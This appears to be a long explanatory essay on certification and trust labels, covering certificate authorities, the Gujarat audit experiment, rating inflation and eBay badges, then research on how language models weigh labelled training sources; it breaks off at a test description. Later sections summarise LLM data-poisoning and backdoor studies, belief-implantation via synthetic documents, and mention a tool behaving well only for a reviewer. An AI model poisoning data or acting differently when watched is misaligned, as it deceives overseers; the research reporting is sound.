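Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can normally issue a certificate for any domain name, so one bad authority endangers every site, including those that never dealt with it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities their software accepts on behalf of users, who have mostly never heard of certificate authorities and could not tell a good one from a bad one.

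In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier but had not disclosed it. Once the false Google certificate became public, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt the next month.

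Symantec was a much larger certificate issuer. In 2017 Google's engineers said it had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called the claims exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Rejecting all its certificates overnight would have broken a large part of the web, so browser makers phased them out during 2018. By then Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. An issuer can evidently become so big that browser makers have to remove it gradually.

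Browser makers have since found a gentler way to stop trusting a certificate issuer. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after a date that autumn. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so websites had time to switch and visitors saw no errors. Google did the same in 2025 to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary, with a cut-off at the end of July. Issuers have more reason to believe a threat of this kind, because it barely affects bystanders, whereas a threat that would harm millions of them is hard to carry out.

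Entrust's offences also differed in kind from DigiNotar's. Entrust had repeatedly broken technical rules, delayed revoking faulty certificates and failed to keep its promises to improve, but nobody had shown that any user was harmed. Browser makers can act on broken rules before there is a victim because they can see much of what an issuer does, whereas investors in Bolton and colleagues' model can punish a rating agency only after a bond defaults.

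#### Public logs

Outsiders can see which certificates an authority has issued largely because of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers developed after the DigiNotar attack. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends it to several logs, and each returns a signed timestamp as a promise to publish the entry. Chrome has rejected new certificates without these timestamps since 2018, and Apple and Mozilla later adopted similar rules. Every log publishes a short code computed from all its entries, so deleting or altering an entry would leave evidence.

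The logs make it hard to use a false certificate in secret, though they don't prevent one from being issued. In 2015 Google used them to find a certificate for its own domain that Symantec had issued without permission, supposedly for testing. If TRUSTe's annual reviews had been logged this way, anyone could have counted the missing ones, and the FTC might have brought its case before 2014.

Someone still has to check the public logs for unauthorized certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in the logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare, which ran its own monitoring, admitted that it should have noticed them.

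#### Expiry and revocation

An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance if someone steals the site's private key. Revocation has long been the weakest part of the system. When a browser checks a certificate's status with the authority, an attacker who controls the connection can block the request, and most browsers connected anyway if they got no reply. Refusing to connect would have been safer, but a fault at one authority could then have cut users off from thousands of sites. Browser makers now send out lists of revoked certificates in advance, though some lists are incomplete.

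A short certificate lifetime avoids the problem because the browser can read the expiry date without contacting another server. The CA/Browser Forum's members voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. If a thief steals a key at a random moment, the certificate has on average half its lifetime left, so the average time available for abuse falls from about 199 days to about 24.

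Short lifetimes also make it faster to remove an issuer. When a browser rejects only an issuer's new certificates, the old ones can last more than a year under the 398-day limit but less than seven weeks under the 47-day limit. However, the shorter limit means sites must renew about eight times a year, which is only practical if software does it. Frequent renewal suits a test of control over a domain name, which a program can repeat with almost no effort. It would have worked much less well for BBBOnline's privacy seal, because people had to assess each applicant and already had a backlog.

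### The power of a few browser makers

A handful of companies can put a certificate authority out of business without going to court. Google alone could probably do it, since roughly two-thirds of browser users use Chrome. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it is judging its competitors. Symantec complained that Google had singled it out when other authorities had made similar mistakes.

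Some decisions also rest more on judgement than on rules. In 2022 Mozilla and Microsoft dropped TrustCor, a certificate authority registered in Panama, after researchers reported its close ties to a company that had distributed spyware in phone apps. Mozilla had no evidence that TrustCor had issued a false certificate. Waiting for such evidence might have allowed another failure like DigiNotar's, but the same reasoning could justify removing an innocent company because of its associations.

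This power has some checks. Mozilla discusses complaints against issuers in public, where the issuers can respond, and the logs let outsiders test the factual claims. Browser makers also decide separately. Of the four, only Microsoft accepted Fina, so Fina's false certificates never worked in Chrome, Firefox or Safari. The removals from DigiNotar to NetLock all followed documented failures, which isn't what one would expect if Google were using its list to remove rivals. None of these checks gives a removed issuer an independent appeal, which seems the most reasonable thing for a critic to ask for.

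The EU has tried a different remedy with a 2024 regulation. It obliges browsers to recognize certain certificates from issuers that European governments supervise, and to show users the identity inside them. During negotiations, hundreds of security researchers warned that a government could use such a rule to protect an issuer that helped it spy on its citizens. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach, but they must notify the authorities, who can order them to restore the certificate. This gives issuers the appeal they otherwise lack, but the appeal goes to the same governments that approved them, which may be slow to admit a mistake.

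## Field experiments on who chooses, pays and checks the certifier

Browser makers can remove a careless certificate authority because they can see its work. Regulators often see only inspectors' reports, and the inspected company usually hires the inspector. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a randomized experiment in Gujarat, India.

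### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to file a yearly audit with the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

Auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report and close a plant for a violation. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so auditors must often have skipped measurements. The reports fooled nobody, as in Lizzeri's model, and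 plants kept buying audits because the law required them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 to a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
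2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900 per audit, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they were not competing for the same clients.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

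The fourth change applied to every audit, so the penalty grew with the number of labels an auditor issued. An auditor with 15 plants who fell from the top group to the bottom one would lose $5,250.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still using the old system, to find out how honest auditors were under it. These auditors did not know that anyone might check their work.

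### What auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust in chimney gases, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

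The table covers all the pollutants measured. Its last two rows assume that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. If they sometimes did, the likelihood ratios would be lower.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
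| Likelihood ratio of a pass, at most | 1.5 | 7 |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, but adjusting for differences between plants that did and didn't file reduced the effect only slightly.

The same audit firms told the truth more often when their pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant and someone might check their work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with more honest ones.

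### Whether pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

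The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions. This was probably because the regulator took severe action mainly against extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Accurate audits gave plants a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on the results.

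Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. Both figures depend on strong assumptions, especially about how much harm pollution does.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got the first three changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything.

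Pay for accuracy began a year later, so its effect is easier to isolate. At the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system relative to the others. But the researchers had also just used the first year's readings to show auditors how they would score accuracy, and the number of firms working in the new system had risen from 18 to 27. The jump suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

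The experiment also does not show how the system would work without researchers running it. The researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money for the fund, but a permanent scheme would need an honest body to assign auditors and probably a levy on plants to provide the money. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

Even so, the results support both Bolton and colleagues' case for fixed fees with oversight and the US Senate's unadopted plan to assign rating agencies to structured deals. But bond ratings are forecasts, which nobody can back-check within two weeks.

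### Garages that compete to pass cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A driver who gets a pass may come back for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to that garage the following year.

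In a study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised its pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each extra competitor, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times that effect.

Several comparisons suggest that competition made garages more lenient, rather than that garages chose to open where cars were cleaner. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which urgently needed customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

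A difference in the testing rules provides further evidence. The test reads a car's computer, which stores fault codes. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, and the car must be driven for a while before they finish. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unfinished self-checks, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made it harder to pass by erasing codes. Each competitor raised pass rates for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, which gives garages more opportunities to be lenient, so the stricter rule may not fully explain the difference.

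These results support Becker and Milbourn's disputed finding that competition inflates credit ratings, in a market where the motive is easier to see. They also fit Bolton and colleagues' argument that adding raters can make ratings worse when the customer chooses the rater. The state relies on the emissions test but can't switch to a stricter garage. In 2010 it revoked the licences of 66 garages and suspended 109, but garages facing more competition were still more lenient.

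### Ratings that rise without a fee

Issuers can be lenient even when nobody pays them. In online labour markets, employers rate freelancers after each job and usually gain nothing from giving a high score. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) found that the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating on one large platform rose from 33% in 2007 to 85% in 2016. Average ratings also rose on four other online marketplaces.

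Freelancers may have improved, just as students may have, but Filippas and colleagues could separate improvement from lower standards because employers also left written comments. They trained a program to predict star ratings from early comments, then applied it to later ones, a method close to the re-marking test suggested earlier for grades. By early 2016 the average rating was 4.86, but the program predicted only 4.25 from the comments. On this estimate, lower standards caused about two-thirds of the rise. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If employers' comments have also become more flattering, the true inflation is larger.

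#### Private and public verdicts

The platform later added a private question about whether the employer would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% of public ratings in the same period were three stars or lower. Among employers who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more, while almost no employers were harsher in public than in private.

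Employers' private answers about whether they would rehire a freelancer can be used to estimate how informative a top public rating (above 4.75 stars) was. About 90% of freelancers whom employers would rehire got a top rating, compared with 26% of those they would not, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. A lower rating was more informative, and meant a 57% chance that the employer would not rehire the freelancer.

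In March 2015 the platform began publishing each freelancer's average private score. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given them a low score. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. The change affected all freelancers at once, so there is no untreated group, but the comments from the same jobs serve as a rough substitute.

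Filippas and colleagues think the private scores rose because employers didn't want to damage freelancers' prospects. As high ratings become common, a mediocre one does more harm, so employers become even more reluctant to give it. The researchers also mention the possibility that freelancers began telling employers how much the private score mattered. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, because the scores were still effectively anonymous.

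Removing the fee is therefore not enough to keep an issuer strict if they sympathize with the holder. The private scores were more honest while they had no consequences for freelancers, but a label that nobody acts on is of little use. Gujarat's auditors also had to decide whether to harm someone they had met, but they faced back-checks and had a financial reason to be accurate.

### eBay's stricter badge

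Inflated ratings can weaken any badge that depends on them. eBay's old "Powerseller" badge required minimum sales and at least 98% positive feedback. Filippas and colleagues cite later data in which about nine out of ten eBay sellers exceeded 98%, so the feedback requirement would have excluded few of them. According to an eBay director, buyers thought the badge meant that eBay endorsed the seller, although the programme rewarded sales volume more than good service.

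In September 2009 eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge, which also limited how many very low ratings and complaints a seller could have. eBay had not previously used its private complaint records to award badges. In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) compared 400 product categories, some of which lost many more badged sellers than others.

A simple version of their model shows why a stricter badge can help both the best and the worst sellers. Suppose a third of sellers offer goods worth $20, a third $60 and a third $100, and buyers pay the average value of the goods they can't tell apart.

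| Seller's goods are worth | Price if the badge covers the top two groups | Price if it covers only the top group |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $40 |
| $60 | $80 | $40 |
| $100 | $80 | $100 |

When middling sellers lose the badge, the best sellers gain because they no longer share it with them. The worst sellers also gain, because the group without badges now includes middling sellers, which makes lacking a badge a weaker sign of poor quality.

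eBay's prices moved in these directions. Relative prices fell for sellers who lost the badge and rose both for those who kept it and for those who had never had it. New sellers also became more common at both ends of the quality range. Among existing sellers, only those who lost the badge and regained it within three months clearly improved their service. Hui and colleagues roughly estimate that buyers were 2% better off on average.

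eBay also gave top-rated sellers lower fees and better positions in search results, which could explain some of their gains. It could not explain why prices rose for sellers who never had a badge, so the badge's new meaning probably mattered too.

A stricter standard isn't always better. AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary of the published study, reports that buyers gained mostly in markets with more complaints. Hui suggests that a ride-hailing service might prefer a lower bar, because passengers need an adequate driver rather than an outstanding one. But scarcity seems to make a badge more valuable to its holders. Elfenbein and co-authors found that certification on eBay's British site helped sellers most in categories where few others had it.

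eBay differed from TRUSTe in having a financial reason to be selective. It earned a commission on sales and gave badge holders a discount, so a badge for an undeserving seller cost it money and could drive buyers away. An issuer in this position may tighten its own standards without the outside controls that Gujarat needed.

### Cheap checks and costly truth

The Gujarat reform worked partly because a second visit could establish the truth at a reasonable cost. When software can do the checking, as it can for control of a domain name, a supervisor can repeat every check instead of a fifth of them. It then matters less who hired the issuer, because applicants have little reason to pay for leniency if every false approval is discovered. If the check is easy enough, relying parties can run it themselves and do without the label.

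Automated checks can also be cheated, as New York's garages did by changing what the computer reported. Bennett and colleagues also describe testers in Atlanta who connected the equipment to a different, clean car and passed 1,400 faulty vehicles in five months. Repeating the test on the stored data would not have exposed this. Someone had to examine the actual car, preferably without warning. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day, but the back-checkers arrived unannounced. A check on an AI tool would need the same precaution, since a developer could make the tool behave well only when it recognizes the reviewer's account.

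Back-checks are much less effective when the truth is hard to establish, as with the accuracy of a news article or the quality of an essay. Suppose 80% of applicants are reliable, and compare the careful issuer from the earlier example with one that approves everybody. A perfect back-checker would reject about 3% of the careful issuer's approvals and 20% of the lax issuer's. With 20 back-checks, a supervisor could catch the lax issuer about four times out of five and would rarely accuse the careful one. If the back-checker misjudges one item in five, the rejection rates become 22% and 32%, and the supervisor needs about 120 checks to tell the issuers apart as reliably.

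More checks won't help if the issuer and the back-checker make the same mistakes. An issuer paid for accuracy is also then being paid to agree with the back-checker, so it does best by predicting the back-checker's answer. Random assignment and pooled payment carry over more easily to such cases, because nobody needs to know the truth to stop applicants from choosing and paying their issuer. On their own, though, they give the issuer no reason to work hard.

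A supervisor can test an inspector by creating cases where the supervisor already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An organization that labels documents could similarly slip articles with deliberate errors into its reviewers' work and count how many they approve. This would reveal careless reviewers with little effort, but it would overstate the label's reliability if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

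## What models learn from labelled training documents

A language model in training cannot check anything outside its training text, so it can learn how reliable a label is only from how well the documents carrying that label agree with the rest of that text.

### Two tags with opposite records

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether models learn from labels which training documents to trust, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases.

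1. The researchers wrote definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags. Both tags were random strings of six characters, so the model could not already know what they meant.
2. In the first stage, the model trained on these definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. Under one tag, the answers always fitted the definition. Under the other they never did. A definition might link "abc" to Socrates, for example, while the answers had "abc" living in the UK.
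3. In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions of new aliases under the same two tags. This time there were no questions and answers, so nothing showed which definitions were true.
4. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted how often the answers fitted the person in the definition.

The model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small for questions about a person's life and larger when the researchers asked directly whose name an alias stood for. Treating the tags differently gave the model no advantage in the second stage, where it learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from documents with each tag.

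Each training example shifts a model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, the shift from a definition with the reliable tag aligned better with the shift from the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is part of the explanation, but they don't know what causes the alignment.

The unreliable tag only partly protected the model. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had learned some of the falsehoods even though the answers contradicted them.

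The effect also appeared in other open language models and in an image classifier whose tags were patterns of pixels. Among Pythia models, it became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size.

#### When the reliable tag is sometimes wrong

In a further experiment, the reliable tag was right with probability α, and the other tag was wrong with the same probability. If both tags are equally common, the reliable tag's likelihood ratio is α/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 the ratio is 1, and the tags had no effect on the model. The difference between the two tags' effects grew as α rose.

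At α = 0.95, a ratio of 19, the model relied more on the tag than on the evidence. It absorbed false definitions with the good tag better than true definitions with the bad tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A label that is nearly always right can therefore do more harm when it is wrong.

#### An unexplained result

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also added a third tag, new to the model, in the second stage. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the alias's definition carried this new tag than if it carried the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. The order reversed when they trained on both stages' data together, so the result may depend on training in two stages. If it held more widely, a forger might do better to invent a new label than to copy a trusted one.

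#### Taking a label back after training

The researchers also tried to read from the model's internal activity which tag an alias's definition had carried. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but failed with the standard word order. The failure is only weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can learn a claim without keeping a usable record of its label. If an issuer of document labels turns out to be corrupt, a trained model may therefore contain no usable record of which claims that issuer labelled. Browsers avoid this problem because each certificate names its issuer, so they can drop every certificate from a corrupt one.

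### When two sources disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then tested which outlet's descriptions the model followed for the remaining 20. They trained separate models for each level of outlet reliability.

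| How often TechNews was right | Likelihood ratio | How often the model followed TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 75% | 3 | 92% |
| 90% | 9 | 100% |
| 100% | unlimited | 98% |

A model that must choose one of two answers does best by always following the more reliable source, so following TechNews 92% of the time is sensible even when TechNews is right only 75% of the time. But this also means a source can become much less reliable before it loses much influence. A developer who tracked only how often the model followed TechNews could hardly tell a perfect source from one that was wrong a quarter of the time.

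The model only had to recall a description, not behave like the chatbot. Early attempts to combine the two tasks were inconclusive.

Both experiments used models that are weak by current standards, and both gave the model far better evidence about the reliability of sources than the web does. The training data had only two main sources and contained many answers that showed how accurate each had been. By contrast, few other documents confirm or refute the claims on a typical website.

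A model also measures reliability by agreement with other text, which can itself be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source seem well supported. If a thousand websites copied one another's errors, they would look consistent, and the model might learn to treat a label they shared as a sign of reliability.

### Web addresses and quality scores

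More recent work attaches labels to ordinary pretraining text, a method called metadata conditioning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* found that a model with 1.6 billion parameters needed a third less data when each document came with its web address. The researchers removed the addresses for the last tenth of training so that the finished model would work without them.

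This gain may have little to do with trust, since showing the model which documents belonged together seems to have been enough. When the researchers scrambled each address into a random string, the model averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training. Training with topic labels written by a language model gave an average of 56.6.

However, that doesn't rule out models learning which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were also random strings, and their model still learned which tag was reliable. The pretraining researchers suggest that a model may learn to favour useful groups of documents, or may only organize the text better without learning which groups are useful.

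The finished model responded to the wording of web addresses. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no address before the question, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. Made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com also improved its results. A model can therefore respond to a provenance label for a site that never existed, and anyone who writes the prompt can add such a label.

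#### Why quality scores seemed not to work

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with URLs matched one trained on 100 billion without them, while quality scores gave no benefit. This seems to conflict with *Beyond URLs*, where Fan and colleagues later that year reported the saving from quality scores described earlier.

The two studies used different versions of the same educational-value score. The dataset included only pages whose score rounded to at least 3 out of 5. The earlier study used the rounded scores, so its labels could only be 3, 4 or 5. The later study multiplied the unrounded score by ten, which gave labels from about 25 to 50. It also tested the rounded scores and, like the earlier study, found no benefit from them.

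The table gives average scores on nine tests after 100 billion tokens of training.

| What came before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Quality score with three values | 46.6 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same every time | 47.1 |
| Quality score with two digits | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |

The five meaningless tokens are a reason for caution, because they produced two-thirds of the improvement that the detailed quality score did without containing any information about the documents. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with a document's quality, so the model may have inferred part of the score on its own.

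The label's position also mattered. When the score came after the document, the three-value version helped but the detailed one did not. Predicting a label at the end gives a model extra practice at judging text, but Fan and colleagues suspect that predicting the detailed score took up too much of the model's capacity. Putting both the address and the detailed score before the document brought no lasting gain over ordinary training.

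All these differences are small. In the earlier study, addresses gave a clear advantage only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without the examples, the model scored 46.9 with addresses and 46.7 without addresses.

Label inflation would probably have the same effect as rounding. If an issuer gave nearly every page a score between 48 and 50, the label would still have two digits but would distinguish few pages. However, these tests measured general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether a model is less likely to treat a false statement as true when it appears on a page with a low score.

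### Credible documents and late warnings

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether training documents can make a model believe a false claim. They say a model believes a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents things it already knew. They used a language model to write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, on these documents mixed with ordinary web text.

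To test whether credible sources were more persuasive, the researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The model absorbed the claims equally well from all three versions. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly.

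This seems to conflict with the result for random tags, but the training data differed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data showed that one tag was reliable and the other was not. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed, and nothing in the fine-tuning data showed that famous institutions were more accurate than invented ones. With 40,000 documents repeating the claim, a famous name may also have had little room to strengthen the model's belief. A test with a few hundred documents, or with two sets that contradicted each other, would better show whether a source's reputation affects what the model believes.

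#### Flagging text as untrue

After training, Slocum and colleagues also warned the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Its belief in the false claims fell only slightly. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference either. The warning had a much larger effect when the model had received a false claim only in its prompt.

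Training instilled claims less firmly when they contradicted basic science. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues briefly tested a warning inside the documents. They replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage, so the model could rely only on the ordinary meaning of the words. When they asked who an alias was, the model had absorbed the "is" statements better. That advantage disappeared for questions about details such as the person's country, so reading that "xyz" is not Cleopatra apparently still led the model to link the two.

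That was a side experiment on one small model, and current models may handle negation better. Even so, leaving out a doubtful document is safer than keeping it and marking it "disputed", because such labels had a weak effect in these experiments.

### Training a model to believe a tag

The experiments described so far left models to work out what a label meant. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained a model to believe whatever appeared inside a particular tag. They wanted to study how models behave under false beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing them, without the new round of training that Slocum and colleagues' method needs for each set of claims.

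Sutradhar and Roger used a language model to invent about 10,000 false facts and write documents that treated each one as true. They then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on these documents, putting the relevant fact in a "facts" tag before each document. They also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with false content.

The researchers tested the model by putting facts it had never seen inside the tag. The original model acted on such a fact without mentioning its source in 9% of its answers to simple questions. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. In one test, the tag stated that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, and the researchers asked for a travel itinerary that accounted for the altitude.

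The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. These words were common when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but rare in the trained model. This makes it less likely that the trained model was only pretending to believe it.

The belief was shallower than one produced by training on a single claim. The model abandoned it more often when a user insisted that reliable sources disagreed, and it had trouble with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. An extra round of training taught it to mention the tag less, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught it to leave out the source without strengthening its belief in the fact.

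It was also hard to limit the effect to cases where the tag was present. At two of the three training speeds the researchers tried, the model treated false facts from its training as true even without the tag. This did not happen at the slowest speed, which they chose to use.

Sutradhar and Roger present the method as a research tool, not something for deployed models. Their result shows that a tag can be persuasive without being accurate, since most of the text inside theirs was false. Jia and Wu's models likewise followed reward marks to wrong answers. Training can give a tag influence over a model, but a separate mechanism has to control who may use the tag. The proposal to reserve a tag for true statements depends on such control.

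### How many mistakes a large label can afford

A likelihood ratio describes an issuer's average performance, so it can hide a small number of harmful documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) added harmful documents to the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to plant a simple fault in every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of harmful documents rather than their share of the data.

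Suppose a developer trains on 10 million documents because they carry a label. To keep the number of bad documents below 250, the issuer must make fewer than 25 mistakes per million labels. In the earlier example, four-fifths of the applicants were reliable and the careful issuer's label had a likelihood ratio of 9. That issuer would let in about 270,000 bad documents. With the same share of reliable applicants, the ratio would have to be about 10,000 to keep the number below 250.

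250 documents is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues planted a fault that appeared only after a particular phrase, so ordinary text provided little training signal against it. They left open whether the same number would work for larger models or more complex behaviour. Replacing something a model has already learned seems to take more documents. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false beliefs typically emerged with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which made up half of the fine-tuning data. The number could be higher still in pretraining, where far more text might support the truth.

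The table shows how the acceptable error rate falls as a label spreads.

| Documents with the label | Mistakes allowed per million if 250 bad documents do harm | Mistakes allowed per million if 2,000 do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| 10 million | 25 | 200 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 2 |

An issuer that labels a hundred times as many documents must therefore make errors a hundredth as often to offer the same protection, but issuers that grow quickly are more likely to become less careful.

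This arithmetic assumes the worst case, in which all the mistakes serve the same purpose, as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents did. If an issuer wrongly approves 100,000 pages with unrelated errors about local history, recipes and football scores, the mistakes will do some damage but won't combine to plant a single fault. A much more accurate issuer could be more dangerous if one applicant was responsible for all its mistakes. Issuers would therefore do better to estimate how many bad documents one determined applicant could get approved.

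A stricter test offers limited protection because an attacker can submit more documents. If the issuer passes 10% of bad documents, an attacker needs to submit about 2,500 to get 250 through. If it passes 1%, the attacker needs 25,000, which a language model can write cheaply. Limiting the number of labels per applicant would help more, if applicants can't get around the limit by opening new accounts. The issuer could also compare documents from different applicants, since documents written for the same purpose probably have something in common.

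Random back-checks are a poor way to confirm such a low error rate. An inspector would have to check about 120,000 documents and find nothing wrong to be 95% sure that the rate was below 25 per million. Checking a fifth of the labels, as in Gujarat, would mean reading two million documents. An inspector who recognized every bad document would find about 50 of the 250. Those 50 would still be useful, because the developer could search the rest of the data for similar documents before training.

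The documents in Souly and colleagues' study had no trust labels. A model that had learned to absorb more from labelled text might need fewer than 250 documents, in which case the limits in the table would be too loose.

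## Whether models believe the more reliable source

A trust label on a document has an effect only if the model reading the document takes the label into account. Researchers test this by showing a trained model a claim from a named source, where the claim conflicts with another source or with the model's own answer, and recording which claim the model accepts.

### False figures from real news sites

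Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, introduced a test called Learn2Discern, which has three steps.

1. The researchers ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984.
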